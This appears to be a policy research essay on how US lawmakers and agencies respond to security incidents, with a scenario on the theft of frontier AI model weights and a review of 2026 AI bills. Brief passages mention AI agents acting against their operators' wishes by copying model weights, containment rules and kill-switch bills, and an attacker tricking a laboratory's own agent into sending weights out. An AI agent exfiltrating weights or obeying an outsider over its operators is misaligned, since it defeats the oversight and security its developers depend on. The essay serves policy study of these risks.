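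Severity probably still mattered somewhat, because deadly bombings elsewhere helped make the Harris and Three Mile Island incidents look urgent. A moderate incident at an AI laboratory might also look urgent only if an unrelated disaster made it seem so.

The two incidents that led to rules fastest, the pipeline shutdown and the anthrax letters, both caused visible disruption. But rules also followed the suspected warhead theft, the F-35 theft and Salt Typhoon, though hardly anyone outside government could see their effects. The blackout of August 2003 was highly visible, yet the resulting statute still took two years.

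### Existing powers and publicity

Four rules came within about five months of disclosure. Agencies issued three of them under powers they already held, and the fourth was the PATRIOT Act. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 came faster than any of them, three days after a product release and without a confirmed breach.

Other agencies had powers but were slow to use them, as the CDC was with pathogen sales and the Defense Department with its own contracts. Existing powers let an agency act sooner once it has decided to, but they do not give it a reason to act.

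Publicity often gave governments a reason to make rules, as it did after the Metcalf shooting and the suspected warhead theft. It was not enough after the Equifax breach or the Hugging Face intrusion, which the press covered heavily. All ten rules in the table came after the incident was disclosed. That looks like a strong pattern, but the table would not include a secret order that followed a secret incident.

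Events at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suggest that publicity can lead to a rule quickly where the government already has the power to issue one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal there over suspected Chinese espionage, which broke on 29 October. On 16 November, 18 days later, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The department may already have been preparing that rule. Still, the government issued a binding AI rule within weeks on chip exports, where its authority was clear, but had issued none on containment after four months.

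### Simple fixes and bills already moving

Governments adopt rules more easily when the security gap is narrow and the remedy is obvious, as with checks on pathogen buyers, vehicle barriers at power plants and TSA's first reporting directive. The best-known proposal for chemical plants was much more demanding because it would have changed how companies made their products.

But a simple rule can also take years to adopt. People who kept dangerous pathogens did not have to register until 2002. A duty to report AI break-ins would be about as simple, and American laboratories still had no such federal duty in December 2026.

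More of the statutes came about because Congress could add them to large bills it was about to pass. Four of the rules in the table needed an act of Congress, and all four were part of larger bills: an anti-terrorism law in 1996, the annual defence bill in 1999, the PATRIOT Act in 2001 and a spending bill in 2006. Congress has also passed separate security laws, for pathogens in 2002 and chemical plants in 2014, but both built on earlier measures. A measure added to a large bill can still fail, as attempts to revive the chemical programme through defence and spending bills did.

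Members of Congress wrote AI bills quickly in 2026. On 23 July, one week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In early September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

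MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill that the same two members introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine them, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

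None of these had become law by early December. The annual defence bill was the obvious way to pass them at the end of the year, but according to Lau and colleagues, the AI provisions lawmakers were trying to add to it concerned chip exports.

Congress also had reasons to act other than the break-ins. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill in September. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told Semafor the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

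### Industry support and party division

The idea that industry decides fits some cases but not others. The chemical industry changed its mind in 2005, shortly before Congress acted, and telephone companies opposed the FCC's ruling shortly before the FCC withdrew it. But the nuclear industry objected to parts of the vehicle rule and got it anyway, with longer deadlines. Chemical companies asked Congress to save their programme in 2023, and Congress let it lapse.

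Industry has influenced what rules say more than whether they appear, so the details of Anthropic's own proposal matter. The company has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require testing, published safety plans, regular outside reviews and reports of major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block it, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

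Under such a law, Commerce could not repeat what it did to Anthropic in June. The draft would also override some state laws. A company can want regulation and still prefer a version that protects it from the most aggressive regulators, as the American Chemistry Council did when it asked for one federal standard. None of the break-ins disclosed by November had come near the draft's threshold for blocking a model, but laboratories would have to report major incidents even below that threshold.

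The laws of 1996 and 1999 passed despite party division. A Republican Congress approved both, and President Clinton, a Democrat, signed them. Party division had more effect on whether rules survived. The FCC withdrew its telephone ruling after control passed to the other party, and one senator's objection was enough to end the chemical programme.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

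The main dispute may be over whether a federal law should override state rules. Lawmakers have not agreed on this, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not accepted the changes, Lau and colleagues report. Similarly, supporters of chemical security agreed that there should be a law but lost years fighting over one part of it.

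### What makes a rule last and work

Two of the ten rules in the table are no longer in force. The chemical programme had an expiry date, and the FCC's ruling rested on a doubtful reading of an old law. The nuclear and pathogen rules had neither weakness and have lasted for decades. A rule's legal basis therefore seems to matter more for its survival than the size of the incident that led to it.

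Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared American security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. They found three reasons for creating such regimes: one careless company could endanger a shared system, a failure could cause a catastrophe, or private firms held sensitive data. The government usually led where a failure threatened public safety or national security. The payment card industry, which wanted to stop fraud spreading through a shared network, wrote and enforced its own rules.

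Each of RAND's four elements of an effective regime has failed somewhere:

- Leadership and capacity. The health department enforces rules on medical records at more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose.
- Security requirements. DHS did not update its computer security guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some companies found that it no longer applied to them.
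- Verification. Some of the scanning tools that check payment companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- Enforcement. Before 2005 NERC could not compel power companies to follow its reliability rules, and some did not fully follow them.

RAND found no single best type of requirement. Detailed instructions are easier to understand and enforce, but some experts told RAND that companies treat them as a checklist.

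The researchers had too little public data to say which regimes produced the best security. When they call a regime effective, they mostly mean that companies complied with it. The four elements are therefore better evidence on how to get companies to follow rules than on how to stop a determined spy.

### The incidents that changed nothing

Ten of the twelve rows in the table end in a rule, but that is not an estimate of how often rules follow incidents, because incidents that changed nothing are easier to forget. People still discuss Harris's mail order, for example, largely because it changed the law. Adding the Llama leak, the intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum and the thefts at Google would lower the share to ten in fifteen, and adding every large corporate data breach would lower it much further.

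Of the ten rules that did come, half arrived within about eight months of disclosure. Only three had arrived by day 141, which the Hugging Face case reached on 4 December. The lack of an American containment rule by then is weak evidence that none will come.

In 2017 hackers used a software flaw that the credit bureau Equifax had not fixed to copy the personal details of about 147 million Americans, including Social Security numbers. Prosecutors later charged four members of China's military. The breach was large, heavily publicised and caused by a basic lapse, so by most of the explanations above, it should have led to a law.

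Congress held hearings, and two Democratic senators proposed letting the Federal Trade Commission inspect and fine credit bureaus, but their bill did not pass. In May 2018 Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files, which helps after a theft but does not protect the data. Broader data-security bills repeatedly met disagreement over whether to override state laws, an issue that also divides Congress on AI.

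After the Equifax breach, regulators that already had powers did more. In June 2018, about nine months after the breach was disclosed, New York's financial regulator required credit bureaus to register and follow its cybersecurity rules. The Federal Trade Commission tightened an existing security rule for financial companies in 2021. The Equifax case therefore suggests that existing powers affect the speed and form of new rules more than an incident's severity or publicity does.

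### How legislators voted after mass shootings

Gun violence allows a fairer test, because researchers can count every mass shooting, whether or not a law followed. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2026) examines how state legislators voted on guns from 2011 to 2022. It scores 14,585 legislators by combining their votes with ratings of whether each bill would tighten or loosen gun laws. It then compares changes in the scores of 90 legislators whose districts had shootings, 53 in all, with changes among legislators whose districts had none.

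The average effect was close to zero, at 0.024 on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely legislators differ, was 0.732. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.105 to 0.152, which rules out an average shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. School shootings and shootings with nine or more deaths made no detectable difference either.

John McKinney, a Republican state senator who represented Newtown, Connecticut, seemed to be an exception because he helped pass strict gun laws after the Sandy Hook school shooting. His score moved sharply towards restriction. Nearly all of the change appears in 2012, though the shooting did not happen until that December. Chen and Kappelman found shifts as large as his about as often among legislators with no local shooting.

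The study challenges the idea that a shocking event changes minds, but it compares local legislators with others, so it would miss the effect of a shooting that moved the whole country at once. It also measures how legislators vote, not which bills reach a vote. A shooting could lead the party in power to pass laws it already favoured without any member changing position. Earlier research cited in the study found that state gun laws after shootings tend to follow party control.

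Guns are also an unusually partisan subject. A Republican legislator in California told the researchers that party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would cost $1 million. Neither party had a comparable line on AI security in 2026, and more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus that November. The study is therefore a better guide to what would happen if AI became a partisan issue than to Congress as it stood that month.

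### Why a disaster might not slow a race

Even if a disaster frightens everybody, it may not change what competitors do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument with a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human mental work. V is the value of the prize and I is the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe each side loses D. The side that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

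- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose two sides are competing to deploy first, with a prize worth 30, a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 100 in a disaster. Deploying first has an expected payoff of 24 − 20 − 10 = −6. The side that comes second wins nothing but still bears the risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −20. Both sides would therefore rather race, although each expects to lose by it. If a smaller disaster persuades them that the real loss would be 200, the payoffs fall to −26 and −40, and racing is still better by 14.

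A warning can even speed up the race. If each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D makes it more anxious to finish first.

A cost that only the deployer bears does change the decision. A penalty of 100 for an unsafe system, with the disaster loss still at 100, lowers the payoff from deploying first to −26, below the −20 for coming second. Tan suggests making companies put down a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. Sharing the prize would also help: in this example, giving the runner-up 40% removes the incentive to race at an expected loss.

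The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released rival models 17 days apart, and neither release put the other company out of business. This does not refute Tan's argument, which concerns a far more powerful future system, but it does limit how far Tan's model applies to laboratories today.

Tan's model also assumes that someone will deploy, so a company can choose only whether to go first or second, and it faces the risk either way. Two companies could avoid the risk if both waited. Tan discusses a rival RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Which model applies may depend on whether each side can check that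 the other has stopped.

The theoretical model's weakest assumption about moderate incidents is that both sides suffer equally. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced legal action and other harms that its competitors did not, and it later held back one of its AI models. Harm to a single company can slow that company down, as the theoretical model predicts.

Tan says a warning would matter if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize. His model is therefore a guide to what a rule should change, but it leaves open whether a disaster would lead governments to adopt one.

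### COVID-19 and the reactor accident of 1979

The blog post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island is a better guide than COVID-19 to how governments would respond to an AI catastrophe. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet the post argues that the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. COVID-19 killed millions, and governments soon lost interest in preventing the next pandemic, which is why some people expect little from them even after a catastrophe. The post attributes the difference to the fact that people regard a pandemic as a natural event but can blame a company and an industry for a meltdown.

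The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The accident added to an existing decline. The COVID-19 example is also flawed, because the pandemic did eventually affect laboratory policy. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for certain dangerous experiments on pathogens. Because the order worked through federal funding, it did not directly bind privately funded laboratories.

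Blame still seems to matter. Scientists and intelligence agencies continue to disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, which has made it hard to build support for any particular rule. People who replied to the post added other differences: one country can prevent meltdowns on its own territory but cannot prevent pandemics alone, and voters notice public spending more readily than the growth they lose to regulation.

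The Hugging Face break-in did very little damage, and its culprit was clear because OpenAI accepted responsibility within five days of the disclosure. In a reply to the post, one commenter had expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation, but feared that a small one would not, and thought small ones more likely. The first four and a half months after the break-in fit that fear, although regulators took about a year and a half to act on Harris's vials and the car at Three Mile Island, both of which did even less harm.

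## What could follow a confirmed theft of model weights

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so predictions about the response must draw on other cases. Suppose that in early March 2027 an American laboratory confirms that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of its most capable model. The theft hurts nobody and interrupts no service. The company tells the FBI and a few other officials, and a newspaper publishes the story in mid-April.

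The precedents suggest that the US government would act within weeks of the theft being reported, but mainly against the thieves and anyone who helped them. A federal rule on how laboratories protect their weights would probably take more than a year, because no agency clearly has the power to issue one.

### How the encryption discoveries raise the stakes

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on AI discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. According to The Paypers, the agencies expected these abilities to reach criminals and hostile states, and wanted companies to upgrade their systems first.

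A theft could bring that moment forward. A foreign intelligence service with the right model might repeat the discoveries in private while banks and hospitals still relied on the old encryption. The statement set no timetable for the upgrades, so the exposure could last for years. Officials would therefore have reason to treat the theft as serious, even though it had hurt nobody, and to keep the details secret.

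### What officials could order without Congress

The laboratory might not have to report the theft to any American regulator, because the state laws require a report only if someone dies or is injured. But if it had signed Europe's Code of Practice, it would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Officials in Brussels could learn of the theft before most members of Congress. The European Commission can already fine a company whose protection it finds inadequate.

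American officials would have four main tools:

1. Export controls. The Commerce Department could make better security a condition of licences for foreign employees' access to the weights. It could also put foreign companies that received the weights on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them.
2. The Defense Production Act. Title VII lets the government demand information, as President Biden did in 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the White House to use it again for cyber and weapons risks, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Such an order could make every leading laboratory describe its defences but not improve them. Title I lets the government move important orders to the front of the queue. IFP (2025), a think tank that wanted data centres built faster and secured better, suggested using Title I for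 equipment such as gas turbines. Officials could do the same for the hardware that a highly secure data centre needs.
3. Procurement. Agencies could refuse to buy from a laboratory until it met a security standard. The existing defence contract clause would not be enough, because it protects the Pentagon's information on a contractor's computers, which would not normally include the weights of a commercial model.
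4. Intelligence support. The NSA and FBI could tell laboratories who was attacking them and how. Mitch and colleagues also suggest giving developers access to the government's personnel vetting and to its penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses. A laboratory could decline all of this help.

None of these matches TSA's power to order a pipeline company to fix its security at once. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to federal agencies. Export law can bind a laboratory, but it is poorly targeted. The June 2026 letter kept two models offline for 18 days without making their weights any safer. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) begins with that episode and calls for intermediate options.

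Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat laboratories' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Dagher (2026) had argued earlier, in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, that existing law could stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Existing law is probably better suited to blocking such sales than to securing laboratories, since export controls let officials forbid a sale but give them much less say over how a company guards what it keeps in the United States.

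### What the pending proposals would do about weights

Most AI proposals in Washington at the end of 2026 cover what a model can do or how to stop it, with little on how its developer protects it from theft. The bills expire with the old Congress in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them before Congress could use them to respond to a theft in March.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Report of this theft | Protection of weights |
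|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA tests before release | None known | None known |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety frameworks, outside verification, incident reports | Yes | Possible, through later rules |
| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | The same, with wider reporting and stricter state laws left in place | Probably | Possible, through later rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut a system down, incident reports | Unclear | None known |
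| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, safety plans, outside reviews, incident reports | Depends on the definition of a major incident | None known |
| Safety and Security Framework | Hazard levels and federal examiners inside laboratories | Only for defence contractors | Yes, checked by examiners |

The FRONTIER Act would close the gap that the state laws leave. The bill counts "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights" as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six House sponsors as of September, three from each party.

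The act could also lead to a duty to protect weights, if a new under secretary of commerce for AI security chose to impose one. The position does not exist yet, and the blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates it. The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which could include weight security, and to write rules for licensing the organisations that verify developers' safety. CDC, which already had staff, missed a similar deadline by two months in 1996.

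The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan outlined her revision on 19 November but had not released the new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, Lau and colleagues report. After the Hugging Face break-in, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add language on containment, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

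The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Such an order would not affect a stolen copy running in another country. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed that break-in two days before Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill.

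According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would have the NSA check AI models for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency might also recommend better security, but it would review models shortly before release, and a thief could copy the weights months earlier.

Anthropic's draft would apply only to the largest developers. If it follows the company's June framework, those are laboratories that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The duties Baker Botts lists from the draft do not include protecting weights. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to avoid foreseeable harm. That duty might cover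 careless handling of weights, but a court would probably not rule on that until after a theft.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned outline from November, deals with theft more directly than the other proposals. Federal agencies would spend six months writing a common scale of AI hazards, with safeguards for each level. Examiners based inside the laboratories, like those who supervise large banks, would then have full access to premises and models, and would test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. They would be present during development, so they could find a weakness before a thief did. But the outline gives no cost estimate and does not name the attackers a laboratory must be able to stop, which leaves much of the work of writing a standard undone.

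### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared three possible security regimes for AI laboratories and a voluntary alternative. The table gives their ratings.

| Option | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval for sale to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
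| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on other industries and interviews, because no such regime for AI existed to measure.

Government standards would need a new statute and an institute within the Commerce Department to test laboratories' defences directly. Only this option explicitly requires protection against foreign states, so a theft by a foreign state would greatly strengthen the case for it.

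The White House could set up an approval process for federal use of AI models without Congress, by extending the programme that approves cloud services. It could withdraw approval from a laboratory that did not meet its security requirements, but could not stop the laboratory from selling to other customers.

An industry body would have engineers who know what works. It could publish a list of certified companies and remove those that broke its rules. But a laboratory that disliked the standard could stay out, so the body's founders would have a reason to make the standard easy to meet. Voluntary cooperation with the government could start within days and would still be useful for intelligence and staff vetting, which only the government can supply.

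RAND's researchers say that the choice should depend on how dangerous officials think AI is and on whether market incentives are enough. A confirmed theft would bear on both, but one theft would not prove that companies lacked incentives, because a well-funded state might have stolen the weights from a company that was trying hard to protect them.

### The first month after the story

The Nvidia scandal of autumn 2026 is the closest recent precedent because it also involved suspected Chinese espionage, a leading American technology company and a sudden newspaper story. The Commerce Department put a major Nvidia customer and six other companies on the Entity List a week after its rule on rented chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, 35 days after the story.

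If officials followed the same pattern after a theft of weights, the first binding measures would restrict foreign companies and perhaps exports of the chips needed to run the stolen model. Export law gives clear authority for both. These measures could slow the thief down, but they would not make the laboratory's other models any safer.

Democratic committee chairs could demand documents and testimony in the same weeks, using subpoenas, which, unlike bills, President Trump cannot veto. Hearings might establish how the thieves got in. That matters because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which would once have investigated a major hack, in January 2025.

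Suspicion could also fall on foreign employees, whether or not the evidence pointed to them. In early October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that an advocacy group then raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies. In the Los Alamos case, investigators settled on Wen Ho Lee too early. The Commerce Department could quickly make a similar mistake, because export licences already depend on citizenship.

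The laboratories would probably also promise improvements. The government could partly base these on ten voluntary practices that the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in October 2026. The practices deal with agents that act against their operators' wishes, particularly agents that copy weights. But National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they do not primarily cover an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. If the foreign service had tricked the laboratory's own agent into sending it the weights, officials would treat that as ordinary hacking.

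### The first year and the new Congress

Within a year, the government could turn some of those promises into contract terms. The Defense Department changed its security clause with immediate effect in 2015, though it then had to give contractors extra time to comply. A reporting rule under the Defense Production Act is also possible, but the Biden administration never finished the one it proposed.

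Congress would have to pass a law to create a general duty to protect weights, and the November 2026 elections made that more likely. Democrats won both chambers, and Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll is weak evidence of demand for laboratory security, because the question also covered data centres, which many people oppose because of their effect on local electricity and water.

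The president's veto would be a smaller obstacle to a rule requiring laboratories to prevent theft than to most AI bills. Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, but one stated aim of his June order was to protect American technology from adversaries. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that Congress could require laboratories to stop Chinese theft of weights before they train more powerful models. He lists this among measures popular with both parties, and thinks some of them might get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, where overriding a veto takes 67. He also thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights, but he gives no evidence for this, which a confirmed theft would provide.

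Disputes within Congress could still cause months of delay. Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed taking AI away from existing committees but hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

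Disagreement over whether federal law should set a minimum standard for states or stop them from going further could delay a broad bill, as a dispute over safer chemicals delayed chemical plant security legislation for years. A narrow provision could avoid that question by requiring reports of theft and letting an agency set security standards. Congress passed a narrow provision of this kind for chemical plants in 2006, and in 1999 it put new rules for weapons laboratories in the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

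If Congress passed such a provision in December 2027 and gave officials 180 days to write the rule, they would finish around June 2028, about 14 months after the newspaper story. States could move faster. Lau and colleagues count six more states where Democrats now have full control. California officials have already proposed security standards, and a bill passed there in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

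### If the theft stayed secret

Much of what follows a confirmed theft would depend on whether a newspaper reports it. If none did, a few officials would still know and could act, because the Commerce Department can send licensing letters privately and agencies can put classified terms in contracts. But these would bind only the companies that received them. Other laboratories might never learn how the thieves got in and could leave the same weakness unfixed.

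The Energy Department was slow to improve its defences while the suspected W-88 theft was secret, and OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach of its internal forum. With a duty to report theft, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the government would at least find out about a theft. Congress might also hear about the theft in classified briefings, but members would find it hard to build support for a bill if they could not discuss the theft openly.

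### If laboratories could not meet the rule

If a capable state stole model weights, Congress might require laboratories to protect against the most capable states, which is roughly SL5. No leading laboratory was close to that in 2026, so regulators would have to halt the laboratories' work, grant exemptions or ignore violations. The Defense Department faced a milder version of this problem, a shortage of assessors, and suspended its outside assessments partly for that reason. Halting work at a leading AI laboratory would cost far more, and people worried about China's progress would strongly oppose it.

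A staged rule would be more likely to succeed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave plants 18 months to build vehicle barriers, and Britain's telecoms code spreads its deadlines over several years. Congress could require a solid SL3 within about a year and set later deadlines for SL4, when laboratories would have the necessary buildings and hardware. The government would have to help laboratories reach SL5, with intelligence, vetted staff and possibly priority orders for equipment.

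Someone would also have to inspect the work. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre would need few inspectors, but they would have to recognise a foreign intelligence service's methods, and the laboratories and the NSA also want to hire people with that skill.
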